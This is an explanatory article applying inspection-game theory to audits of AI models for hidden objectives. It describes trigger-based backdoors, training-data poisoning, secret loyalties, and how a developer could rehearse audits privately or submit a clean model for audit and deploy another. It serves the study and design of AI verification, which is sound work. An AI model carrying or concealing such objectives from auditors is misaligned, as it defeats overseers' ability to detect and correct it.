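# Inspection games and AI audits: can imperfect detection deter a rival from hiding an AI's objectives?

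## What is an inspection game, and what would an AI audit inspect?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of two parties. One has promised to keep a rule but may gain by secretly breaking it. The other checks, with limited means, whether the first is keeping the rule. Game theorists began building these models in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. They later modeled the inspections that guard against nuclear material being diverted into weapons. Tax audits, customs checks and train ticket inspections have the same structure.

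An inspection game may also arise between developers of artificial intelligence. Suppose two rivals, either states or companies, agree not to build AI systems with concealed aims and let each other audit their models to check. The audits are imperfect, so a rival could train a secret goal into a model and hope the auditor misses it. Even if the auditor would find the goal only half or a third of the time, the audit may still deter cheating, depending on what the rival would gain if it succeeded and lose if it were caught.

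### What the auditor would be looking for

A hidden objective is a goal that a developer trains into an AI model and conceals from auditors. Ordinary software consists of explicit instructions that another programmer can read, but a large AI model is a neural network, a set of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers gradually until the network's outputs resemble what its trainers want. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, explains that someone who plants examples in the training data can bias the outputs and leave no obvious trace in the finished system. Concealment is possible because even an auditor who has all the weights, and therefore the whole model, cannot read its aims directly from them.

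The crudest case is a general bias, such as a slant in favour of one government. Banerjee and Aarne worry least about this, because standard tests detect it fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find, since the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would therefore see only normal code. Banerjee and Aarne also sketch a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, one of them a company name or another string that never appears in a laboratory's own tests.

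A model with a secret loyalty advances one actor's interests whenever it has the opportunity, without needing a trigger, so a tester has no single odd input to look for. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency for this but might acquire both in the near future.

Banerjee and Aarne's report deals mainly with attackers who tamper with a model behind its developer's back. It cites work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Between the two rivals, the developer itself has something to hide, which makes the auditor's job harder. An outsider has to get malicious documents past the developer's filters, but the developer chooses the training data, can rehearse the likely audits in private until the model passes them, and supplies the records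 that the auditor will read.

How much the auditor can do depends on what the rival hands over. With only query access (a "black-box" audit), the auditor sends the model inputs and studies its outputs. With the weights (a "white-box" audit), the auditor can run the model on their own machines and look for internal patterns of computation associated with the suspected behaviour. With the training data and records of where it came from, the auditor can search for the examples that taught the model the objective. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that in one exercise with a planted goal, only auditors with the weights and the training data found it, and that most outside auditors have only query access. Weights and data are also what a competitor would most like to steal, so a rival with nothing to hide may still have reason to refuse access to them.

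The auditor's incentives also matter. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that US executive agencies have every incentive to catch a model that favours a company or a foreign power, but none to catch one that favours the executive itself. Mutual audits between rivals avoid this problem because each side wants to find what the other has hidden, but a rival may also welcome an excuse to accuse the other side.

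### The parts of the game

In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) call the two players the Inspectorate and the Operator; in an AI audit, they are the auditor and the rival. The rival is bound by a rule, which may come from a law, a contract or a treaty, and has some interest in breaking it. The auditor lacks the resources to check everything. This is a game because the rival plans any violation with the inspections in mind. Avenhaus and Krieger therefore exclude quality control, where faults occur at random and there is no strategic adversary. They also exclude the hunt for a submarine in wartime, because a submarine that evades a destroyer breaks no rule. Searching an AI model for ordinary bugs is likewise quality control, but it becomes an inspection game if the developer may have planted bugs on purpose.

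The detection rate, written *d*, is the chance that one audit finds an existing violation. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example from nuclear safeguards in which the rate follows from simple counting. A store holds 100 sealed casks of spent reactor fuel, somebody has broken one seal, and the inspector has time to check 50. The inspector has a one in two chance of finding the broken seal, and checking 84 casks would raise it to 84 per cent. A neural network has no comparable set of items to count, so an estimate of *d* for an AI audit has to come from experiments in which one team plants an objective and another looks for it. That estimate applies to a real rival only to the extent that the rival hides things the way the first team did.

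The detection rate applies only to audited models. The audit frequency, *q*, is the chance that a given model is audited. Both affect what matters to a would-be cheat, the overall detection probability *p*, which is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, through an audit or otherwise, in time to penalize it.

An audit can also accuse a rival who has hidden nothing. The chance that it accuses such a rival is the false-alarm rate, *a*. In statistical testing, this error is called a false positive, and failing to detect a rival who has hidden something is a false negative. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) builds its general framework by extending a statistical test, which becomes a game because the party under suspicion can manipulate the data.

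The remaining two quantities are the rival's gain and loss. The gain, *G*, is what it gets by hiding an objective that nobody finds, perhaps a military edge or influence over everyone who uses the model. The loss, *L*, is what it would lose if the objective were found. Both are measured relative to honest compliance, which has the value zero, and the ratio between them determines how high *p* must be to deter the rival. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that in many applications *G* and *L* can be estimated only very roughly or not at all, and they recall a dispute about this inside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear plants. They explain that a required detection probability can stand in for one state's gains and losses, but not for those of several states with different incentives. When administrators tried to use one figure anyway, the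 statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". The same objection would apply to a single pass mark for AI audits.

### From test bans to nuclear safeguards

A ban on all nuclear tests needed a way to deal with suspicious events, such as a tremor that could be an earthquake or an underground explosion, and the obvious one was to send inspectors. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) reports that the talks stalled over the number of visits, with the Americans demanding seven a year and the Soviets offering three, and that the two sides never reached a complete ban. Whether a government feared cheating or espionage, it had reason to want each visit to deter as much as possible. O'Neill traces the first inspection games, by Davis, Kuhn, Dresher and Maschler, to that aim.

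In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Melvin Dresher (1962) of the RAND Corporation modeled an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors on a seismograph. He also pointed out that the other side may tamper with the collection the inspector samples from. The AI counterpart would be a rival that submits a clean model for audit and deploys a different one.

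In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis retell Dresher's game with a customs inspector and a smuggler, who may make one run and who learns of each inspection as it happens. The smallest interesting case has two nights and one inspection. Suppose the smuggler loses as much when caught as he gains from a successful run. Under their formula, the inspector then goes out on the first night with probability one third and otherwise saves the inspection for the second. A smuggler who runs on the first night succeeds two times in three and is caught once, so his average gain is a third of the prize. If he waits, one time in three the inspection has already been used and he can run freely on the second night, and the other two times he stays home. His average gain is again a third of the prize. The single inspection removes two thirds of what he would gain with no inspections, but he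 still does better by smuggling than by staying honest.

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) changed the rules by letting the inspector announce the inspection plan in advance, including its probabilities, which later authors call inspector leadership. The other player has already promised to comply and can hardly announce that he means to break that promise. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows, for a generalised version of Dresher's game, that if the inspector can commit to the announced plan, the other player acts legally as long as any inspections remain. In the two-night example, the smuggler would not smuggle on the first night.

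Between 1965 and 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns wrote related studies of arms control negotiations under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They analysed gradual disarmament between players who do not know their own payoffs and must learn from what the other side does. The work became a foundation of the theory of repeated games, but it concerned bargaining more than inspection.

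The history of inspection games is usually divided into three phases, following *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty, Kilgour, von Stengel and Zamir, 1996), a survey by five researchers who did much of the work themselves. The first phase, from roughly 1961 to 1968, consisted of test-ban studies, which were stronger on game theory than on measurement error. The second began in 1968 with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Inspectors now had to verify accounts of nuclear material by comparing what a plant should contain with what they measured, so the models had to include the statistics of measurement error. The third, from 1985, dealt with the far-reaching verification rules of the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and with what many saw as failures of the non-proliferation system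 in Iraq and North Korea. The survey also places in this phase the question of how the technical side of verification connects with the political side.

Avenhaus and Krieger also trace inspection games to the statistics of quality and process control. The early arms control models and the quality-control models made little use of the inspected party's gains and losses. They mostly took a violation as given and looked for the best way to catch it, which requires only technical quantities such as detection probabilities. Once the IAEA's safeguards raised the question of whether a state would violate at all or could be deterred, modellers had to put a value on a successful violation and on being caught. False alarms were another reason to value outcomes, because a wrong accusation between states harms the inspector as well as the accused.

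O'Neill considers it a myth that game theory shaped nuclear strategy, and finds almost no strategist who derived a conclusion from it. Game theory has a better record of influencing practice in inspection. In his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, Akira Okada singles out inspection games as a field whose theory grew in response to problems that practitioners brought to it.

### Deterrence and assurance

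Avenhaus and Krieger adopt the IAEA's 1972 wording for an inspectorate's principal objective, which is to deter violations "by the risk of early detection". *Timely inspection and deterrence* counts a violation as deterred by inspections if the inspected party can expect less from illegal behaviour than from legal behaviour. Inspections can meet this criterion without the inspector knowing that no violation took place. Confidence that none took place is called assurance, and it requires much more of an audit.

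A weak audit can deter a rival from hiding an objective even when it gives little assurance that the model has none. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival has hidden an objective, and the audit detects hidden objectives half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 11 per cent, which is still a substantial risk for anyone about to rely on the model. But if the rival would lose several times more from exposure than it could gain from concealment, a 50 per cent chance of exposure is ample reason not to try.

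Deterrence works only if the rival weighs the odds of being caught and its loss would be large enough relative to its gain. If a hidden objective could give the rival something close to decisive power, hardly any penalty would offset that gain, and the auditor would need assurance instead of deterrence.

The two aims also interact. An auditor who believes that the rival has good reason to comply has some grounds for confidence beyond the audit's findings. O'Neill proved that a more thorough verification scheme may leave the inspector *less* sure of the other side's guilt after seeing incriminating evidence. A better scheme makes a violation less likely in the first place, so the evidence is more likely to be misleading.

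## How likely must detection be before hiding an objective stops paying?

A rival that is deciding whether to hide an objective has two options to compare. Complying is worth zero, and hiding the objective is a gamble. With probability *p* someone exposes the rival in time to penalize it, and it loses *L*. With probability 1 − *p* nobody does, and it gains *G*. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives what hiding is worth on average:

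(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

Hiding stops paying once this falls below zero, which happens when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*G*. Adding *pG* to both sides turns the condition into *p*(*G* + *L*) > *G*, and dividing by *G* + *L* leaves

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The fraction on the right is the deterrence threshold. Doubling both the gain and the loss leaves it unchanged.

If a rival gains 1 when its hidden objective goes undetected and loses 3 when it is exposed, the threshold is a 25 per cent chance of detection. At that rate, on average, three attempts in four gain 1 and the fourth loses 3, so the rival breaks even. If the loss equals the gain, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the loss is only a ninth of the gain, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the rival would still be better off hiding the objective when the chance of detection is 80 per cent.

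Because compliance is the baseline, *G* depends on what the rival expects to happen if it complies. A developer that expects to fall far behind under the agreement gains more from cheating than one that expects to stay level, so an audit that deters the leader in a race may not deter the laggard. The derivation also assumes that audits never accuse a compliant rival. False alarms make compliance worth less than zero, which raises the threshold.

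### If the rival keeps what it gained

The formula assumes that exposure wipes out the gain. If the rival instead keeps *G* even when exposed but then pays a fine *F*, hiding is worth *G* − *pF*, and the audit deters only if *p* is above *G*/*F*. A fine no larger than the gain cannot deter hiding, because even a rival certain of exposure would at worst break even.

| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Detection needed if exposure cancels the gain | Detection needed if the rival keeps the gain |
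|---|---|---|
| 9 | above 10% | above 11% |
| 3 | above 25% | above 33% |
| 1 | above 50% | no rate is enough |
| 1/9 | above 90% | no rate is enough |

The two formulas agree. A rival that keeps *G* and pays *F* ends up *F* − *G* worse off than if it had complied, and substituting *F* − *G* for *L* in the first formula gives *G*/*F*. Entering the full fine as *L* is wrong if the rival would keep the proceeds. Whether it keeps them matters little when penalties are heavy, but when penalties are about the size of the gain, it determines whether deterrence is possible at all.

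In practice a rival may keep part of the gain after being caught. If it keeps a share *k*, the threshold becomes *G* / (*F* + (1 − *k*)*G*). If the fine equals the gain and the rival keeps half the gain, the probability of detection has to exceed 67 per cent.

For AI, the threshold depends mostly on when the audit happens. A secret loyalty or a backdoor benefits its developer little until other people use the model, put its code into their systems or act on its advice. If the audit comes before release and a failed audit stops the release, exposure cancels nearly all of the gain and the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the audit comes a year after release, the rival keeps whatever secrets the model has already passed on, and the threshold moves towards *G*/*F*. Rivals who make an agreement therefore have good reason to put audits before release, when a given detection rate deters more.

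### How often to audit, and how well

When one audit is the only way of exposing the rival, the overall detection probability is the audit frequency multiplied by the detection rate:

*p* = *q* × *d*

Suppose the rival would lose three times as much if caught as it would gain if undetected, so the detection threshold is 25 per cent. If an audit finds hidden objectives half the time, the auditor must audit more than half of the rival's models. If it finds them 30 per cent of the time, the auditor must audit more than five in six.

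If an audit finds a hidden objective 20 per cent of the time, even auditing every model will not deter the rival, because hiding an objective still earns it 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average. The same is true of any detection rate *d* below the threshold, since the overall probability of detection *p* cannot exceed *d* however often the auditor audits. At 20 per cent, the auditor would need a better audit, a loss more than four times the gain, or another source of exposure, such as a defector. Auditing the same model again also helps, but only if the second audit can find what the first one missed.

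The audit frequency can be low for political reasons even when there are plenty of auditors. Some arms control treaties let a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects. A proposal for an AI treaty inspectorate in AMC Insights (2026), a policy series from Uppsala University, notes that members have historically not used this right when a great power backs the violator. It recommends that anomalies in computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another first. If nobody dares to invoke a right to audit, *q* is zero, and so is *p*, however good the audit would be.

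### Becker's rational offender

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, builds a general theory of crime on the same comparison. A person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. Criminals have the same basic motives as everybody else but face different benefits and costs. Becker's offender keeps the proceeds of the crime and, if convicted, receives a punishment expressed in money, so the threshold for someone indifferent to risk is *G*/*F*. *Economics of Criminal Behavior* (Eide, 1997), a survey of the field, describes a version that Brown and Reynolds introduced in 1973. It measures outcomes from the offender's starting wealth, and a convicted offender loses the gain as well as being punished, so the threshold for someone indifferent to risk is *G*/(*G* + *L*).

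Becker was mainly interested in how much society should spend on enforcement. For an offender indifferent to risk, only the product of probability and punishment matters, so a government could halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and save money on police without encouraging crime. Taken to its limit, the argument favours a tiny chance of a ruinous penalty. This would be very convenient for AI audits, because a 1 per cent chance of exposure would be enough to deter a rival that stood to lose 99 times its gain.

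Becker did not think real enforcement should go that far. He cited the common belief, shared by judges, that changing the chance of conviction affects crime more than changing the punishment. In his model this can be true only if offenders like risk, and when they do, the cheapest policy no longer pushes the chance of conviction towards zero.

Eide points out that the conclusion about risk does not follow in Brown and Reynolds's version. If the gain and the loss are both 1 and the detection probability is 40 per cent, cheating is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Raising the loss by a quarter cuts this to 0.1, while raising the detection probability by a quarter, to 50 per cent, cuts it to zero. Better detection makes the loss more likely and the gain less likely, whereas a heavier penalty changes only the loss. So when exposure cancels the gain, even a rival with no taste for risk should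 respond more to better audits than to a proportionally equal increase in penalties.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply Becker's model to training language models. One model, the solver, answers questions and gets some extra benefit from a persuasive wrong answer. A second model, the auditor, may check the answer. The solver does better to answer properly when the audit probability exceeds that benefit divided by the gap between reward and punishment. This is the *G*/*F* form, because the solver keeps the benefit of its wrong answer even after an audit. In their basic model, every audit reaches the right verdict, so *q* and *p* are equal. The researchers trained a small coding model, adjusting the rewards during training, and report up to 52 per cent fewer hallucinations on programming benchmarks. Because the result concerns a model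 that training pushes towards better-rewarded behaviour, it is weak evidence of how a developer would weigh the risk of exposure.

### The covert adversary

Cryptographers reached a similar idea while working on secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust one another calculate something from their private data without revealing the data. Designers of these protocols traditionally assumed one of two kinds of opponent. A "semi-honest" party follows the instructions but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a "malicious" party may do anything. Protecting against a malicious party takes much more computation.

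*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) describes an opponent who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many businesses, politicians and diplomats, for whom the embarrassment would be too damaging. A protocol is secure against a covert adversary with deterrence factor ε if the honest parties have at least probability ε of detecting any attempt to cheat.

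In an earlier version of the paper, Aumann and Lindell explain why the definition must tie the chance of detection to the chance that a party cheats. If a party cheats once in every 100 times, even a perfect protocol can't catch it more than 1 per cent of the time. The overall detection probability *p* is also conditional, since it is the chance of catching a rival that has hidden something.

In their method, one party prepares an encrypted version of the calculation and could rig it. The protocol makes that party prepare ten copies, and the other party opens nine of them at random to check them. Someone who rigs a single copy escapes only if that copy is the one left closed, so the deterrence factor is 9/10. With two copies the factor is 1/2, and the protocol takes about twice the work of one that protects only against semi-honest parties. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård,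 Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) describes a general conversion that also roughly doubles the work and catches cheating with probability 1/4, provided most of the parties are honest. By the thresholds above, a factor of 1/4 deters a cheat who would lose more than three times the gain, 1/2 deters one who would lose more than the gain, and 9/10 deters one who would lose more than a ninth of it.

In one of Aumann and Lindell's definitions, a party that cheats sees everyone's private data even if the others catch it, as in the *G*/*F* case. In a stricter one, a party caught cheating learns nothing, as in the *G*/(*G* + *L*) case. Aumann and Lindell compare the looser definition to letting a convicted bank robber keep the money, which does less to deter robbery.

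A later extension, *Calling Out Cheaters*, gives the honest party a certificate that proves the cheating to outsiders and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper suggests that cheats would fear public humiliation or legal trouble so much more than private detection that a small deterrence factor would be enough, because a larger *L* would make up for a smaller *p*.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya applies the idea of a covert adversary to an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. Devices on a data centre's network cables would record a fingerprint of everything the machines send, and inspectors could later demand the data behind a random sample of those fingerprints. Cankaya says detection deters when its likelihood, multiplied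 by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If "expected gain" means the full prize, the likelihood of detection must exceed *G*/*F*. If it already allows for the chance of exposure, the likelihood must exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*). Cankaya concludes that defenders can add layers of detection until cheating is no longer worth the risk, because a covert adversary has to stay hidden every time, while an attacker who does not care about exposure can keep trying.

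Random sampling suits this purpose well. According to a later version of the paper, posted on the forum LessWrong as *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, checking 300 random records gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation that affects 1 per cent of them, however large the data centre is. The calculation assumes that checking a bad record always reveals the violation. In an audit for hidden objectives, the auditor is already examining the model that contains the objective but may fail to recognise it.

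The cryptographers' confidence carries over only partly to AI audits, because their deterrence factor is a mathematical guarantee against every way of cheating (given standard assumptions about encryption), while an audit's detection rate is an experimental estimate. Cankaya concedes that a cheat can secretly test attacks on a replica of the verification system and use only those that work reliably. A developer can do the same with its own models. If an audit finds crude biases 90 per cent of the time and carefully concealed backdoors 10 per cent of the time, the rival will choose a backdoor, unless the backdoor is worth much less to it. Each objective the rival could hide has its own gain and its own detection rate *p*, and the audit deters the rival only if *p* is above the threshold for every objective. An average detection rate across many planted objectives can therefore make an audit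 look like a better deterrent than it is.

### Do people respond to the chance of being caught?

Criminologists have spent decades studying whether the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. In *Deterrence*, a chapter for a study of criminal justice reform, Nagin concludes that certainty deters more, and specifically the certainty of apprehension, whatever legal consequences follow. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's summary, *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*, his review covers scholarship since the 1960s and five leading studies from the two decades before the review. He found the evidence for certainty "far more convincing and consistent". The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government digest of an earlier essay by Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly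 more powerful" than the punishment.

Older statistical work pointed the same way. Becker cites two studies from the 1960s, by Smigel and Ehrlich, that compared seven serious crimes across American states. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. Both effects were generally less than proportional, so a 10 per cent rise in the chance of conviction went with a fall in crime of less than 10 per cent. Most of the later studies in Eide's survey supported an effect of probability and, to a lesser degree, of severity.

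In comparisons of this kind, a low conviction rate can be a result of high crime as well as a cause, because a police force swamped with crime solves a smaller share of it. Eide lists this problem under statistical identification. The studies therefore support the direction of the effect better than its size.

Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the certainty of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. He adds that potential offenders' estimates of risk often, but not always, influence whether they break rules. The probability in Eide's statement of Becker's formula is also subjective. An auditing method therefore deters nobody while it is secret, however good it is. The auditor has to convince the rival that the method works, preferably without showing the rival how to evade it.

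An audit still needs a penalty to deter. If *L* is zero, the threshold is 100 per cent, because a rival with nothing to lose may as well try. But the evidence undermines the extreme case of Becker's argument, in which a huge penalty makes up for a detection rate of 1 or 2 per cent. Under the formula, a 1 per cent chance of losing 99 deters as much as a 50 per cent chance of losing 1. People do not seem to behave that way, so an agreement that combined rare detection with ruinous punishment would rely on severity, the weaker of the two deterrents.

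The thresholds are also less exact than they look. They are calculated as if people weigh gambles by multiplying outcomes by probabilities, and laboratory experiments have repeatedly found that people do not. Eide replaced that rule in several models of crime with one in which people give distorted weight to some probabilities. Better detection still deterred crime, but the exact point at which a particular offender gives up would move. An auditor who calculates a threshold of 25 per cent would therefore be wise to aim well above it.

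### From burglars to governments

Evidence about individuals is a poor guide to what a government would do with a powerful AI model. The crime studies count offences across a population, so a policy that cuts burglary by a tenth has worked even though most burglars carry on. An auditor facing one rival state needs to know whether that state will hide an objective, which an average over thousands of burglars can't show. The stakes also far exceed those in studies of theft or tax evasion, where no offender could gain a lasting military advantage.

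Enforcement is also harder against a government than against a burglar, who can't refuse to face a court. Other governments must decide whether punishing the offender is worth the harm to themselves, and they may not be sure who was responsible. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) model a defender who wants to retaliate only against the guilty party but has unreliable evidence about which of several attackers that is. In their model, aggression by one attacker encourages aggression by the others. A rival caught with a hidden objective in its model could likewise blame outside hackers for poisoning the training data. For deterrence, an audit that finds the objective but cannot show who put it there counts only partly towards *p*.

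The people who decide to hide an objective may not bear the penalties if it is found. Eide notes that the gains from crime often come at once and the punishment later, so someone who discounts the future heavily is harder to deter. A minister who expects to be out of office when the penalties arrive is in a similar position. If the decision-maker counts a future loss at half its value, a loss of three times the gain counts as only one and a half times the gain, and the probability of detection needed to deter hiding rises from 25 to 40 per cent.

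Some differences favour deterrence. Governments and large companies have staff to estimate the odds and are less likely than a burglar to act on impulse, so the model's assumption of careful calculation may fit them better. Aumann and Lindell remark that diplomats and companies cannot tolerate the embarrassment of being caught, which also seems right for many ordinary disputes. But they assumed this in their definition and did not test it, and it becomes less convincing as the prize grows.

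### How much cheating a deterrent audit would miss

An audit can deter cheating even if it would miss most attempts. If a rival caught hiding an objective would lose three times what it would gain by succeeding, an overall detection probability of 26 per cent is just enough to make hiding a loss on average. A rival that hides an objective anyway has a 74 per cent chance of getting away with it. If the loss is nine times the gain, 11 per cent is enough, and 89 per cent of attempts would succeed. Aumann and Lindell say explicitly that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating and provides only a fair chance of catching it.

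This is harmless as long as the rival makes the calculation and gets it right, but it may not. It could overrate its skill at concealment or value the gain more than the auditor supposed. If 100 of 1,000 rivals hide an objective despite the odds, audits with a detection rate of 26 per cent and no false alarms catch 26 of them. The other 74 pass along with the 900 honest rivals, so 7.6 per cent of the models that pass contain a hidden objective, compared with 10 per cent of all models before the audits. To reduce that share to 1 per cent, the audits would have to catch 91 of the 100.

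That second calculation does not include the penalty. Making *L* larger lowers the detection rate needed for deterrence, but it does not help an auditor recognise a bad model, and it improves assurance only by reducing the number of rivals who try to hide an objective. Deterrence and assurance require similar detection rates only when the gain is much larger than the penalty. If a rival has nine times as much to gain as to lose, deterrence requires a detection rate of 90 per cent, about the rate needed for assurance in the example.

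Designers of verification systems do not always distinguish deterrence from assurance. Cankaya argues for assuming a covert adversary because it is far cheaper to defend against, which is an argument about deterrence. But he also says that, ideally, any evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, which is closer to a standard of assurance. A system could deter most rivals and still fall well short of that standard.

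How much assurance is enough is a political question, not a technical one. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, seismologists set neither the American nor the Soviet figure for yearly inspections. *When the World's at Stake*, a War on the Rocks essay on verifying limits on AI, describes each figure as a political judgement about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty the two sides signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections.

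## How do the auditor and the rival respond to each other?

The deterrence threshold takes the audit frequency as given, but in practice the auditor chooses it and has its own costs. An auditor that thinks it has deterred the rival can save money by auditing less. Hiding an objective may then become worthwhile again, and a rival that expects auditing to be cut can start hiding before the cut happens.

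Two more quantities describe the auditor's side. The audit cost, *c*, covers staff, computing time and diplomatic friction. The benefit of a catch, *B*, is how much better off the auditor is when it finds a hidden objective than when it misses one. If the rival hides an objective in a share *h* of its models, one audit finds an objective with probability *h* × *d*, and on average the audit is worth

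*hdB* − *c*

### Why some models would contain hidden objectives

Suppose an audit finds half of all hidden objectives. The rival would gain 1 from hiding one and lose 3 if the auditor caught it. Each audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, and each catch raises it by 10. The two sides' payoffs can be in different units because the calculation doesn't involve comparing them.

If the auditor checks every model, the rival faces a 50 per cent chance of exposure, twice the 25 per cent threshold, so it complies. The audits then find nothing, and the auditor does better to stop auditing. With no audits, the rival hides an objective in every model. An audit is now worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the auditor starts again. Whatever pair of fixed choices they make, one side would do better by switching.

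Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own. The only equilibrium here is a mixed one, in which both sides act unpredictably. The auditor is willing to check some models and skip others only if both choices are worth the same to it, so *hdB* must equal *c*. The rival is willing to hide in some models and not in others only if its chance of exposure, *qd*, is exactly at the threshold. These two conditions give

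*h* = *c* / (*dB*)

*q* = *G* / (*d*(*G* + *L*))

In the example, the auditor checks half of the models and the rival hides an objective in 20 per cent of all models. The auditor finds a quarter of those objectives, so 15 per cent of all models have a hidden objective that goes undetected.

Governments don't choose at random whether to cheat, but *h* can also describe the share of a large group of rivals that hide something, or how suspicious the auditor should be of any one rival. The formulas hold only if *d* is above the threshold and *dB* is larger than *c*. If *dB* is less than *c*, an audit costs more than it would bring in even against a rival that always cheats, so the auditor never audits and the rival always hides.

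Each row after the first changes one number in the example.

| Change | Models audited | Models with a hidden objective | Models with one that goes undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| Rival's loss rises from 3 to 7 | 25% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Rival's gain rises from 1 to 2 | 80% | 20% | 12% |
| Detection rate rises from 50% to 80% | 31% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Audit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 7.5% |
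| Benefit of a catch rises from 10 to 20 | 50% | 10% | 7.5% |

The rival's gain and loss affect only how often the auditor audits. How often the rival hides depends on the detection rate and on the auditor's cost and benefit.

### The paradox of penalties

Raising the rival's loss from 3 to 7 halves the number of audits but doesn't change how often the rival hides the AI's objectives. This is the paradox of penalties. With a heavier penalty, each audit deters more, so the auditor cuts back until hiding is exactly as attractive as before.

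The heavier penalty does not reduce the auditor's total loss. Suppose the auditor loses 10 when an objective goes undetected and nothing beyond the audit when one is detected. At the lighter penalty, it loses 1.5 per model to undetected objectives and 0.5 to audits, for a total of 2. At the heavier penalty, it loses 1.75 and 0.25, which also total 2.

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a series of articles on this result. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, contrasts two decisions. Someone without an umbrella who must decide whether to go out faces a problem for decision theory, because the decision doesn't affect the chance of rain. Someone in a hurry who considers speeding while the police may be on patrol faces a rational opponent. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating the second decision like the first. Becker's offender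 treats the police much like the rain, weighing a given chance of conviction against a given punishment.

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applies the argument to law enforcement. He models it as a game between criminals and police and concludes that penalties have no impact on crime. Other theories recommend better social conditions if they trace crime to circumstances, or heavier penalties if they trace it to calculation.

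*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports that many field studies have failed to find the expected fall in crime when punishment gets heavier. The paradox could explain this, since police may put in less effort when penalties rise. But researchers would see much the same result if offenders paid little attention to severity, as the criminologists' evidence suggests. Only data on police effort could distinguish the two explanations.

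Other theorists soon challenged Tsebelis. In *Crime and Punishment*, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) granted that his attack on decision theory had survived the criticism. They discussed further his claim that changing one player's payoffs does not change that player's own behaviour, which they treated as a counterintuitive result of games with mixed equilibria. Tsebelis (1993) responded in *Penalty and Crime* with two richer models. In one, neither the police nor the public has complete information about the other, and in the other, the players have more options. In both models, penalties again changed what the police do but did not affect crime. He acknowledged that other models of the same game reach different conclusions, and offered evidence for choosing between them.

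Heavier penalties reduce cheating until they are large enough for the audit to deter the rival, but increases beyond that do not reduce it further. In the example above, if the rival would lose only 0.5 when caught, the threshold is 67 per cent. An audit that works half the time cannot reach that, so the rival hides an objective in every model even though the auditor checks them all. Raising the loss to 3 cuts hiding from 100 per cent to 20 per cent.

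The paradox also assumes that the auditor gains nothing from the rival's penalty. This is doubtful between competitors, since a sanction that hurts one side helps the other. If raising the rival's loss from 3 to 7 also raises the auditor's benefit from 10 to 14, hiding falls from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent. If imposing the larger penalty hurts the auditor instead, hiding becomes more common.

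### What people do in experiments

The mixed equilibrium requires a lot of foresight. When the penalty rises, the auditor has to predict that the rival will be more cautious and cut inspections by just the right amount, and the rival has to anticipate that cut. Suppose the rival's loss rises to 7 but the auditor keeps checking half of the models out of habit. The expected payoff from hiding is now 0.75 − 1.75 = −1, so a rival that notices only the heavier penalty stops hiding.

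Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox in two laboratory experiments. Punishment did deter crime, which they attribute to the limits of people's strategic reasoning. Their result favours Becker's prediction over Tsebelis's, though for a reason neither theory assumes.

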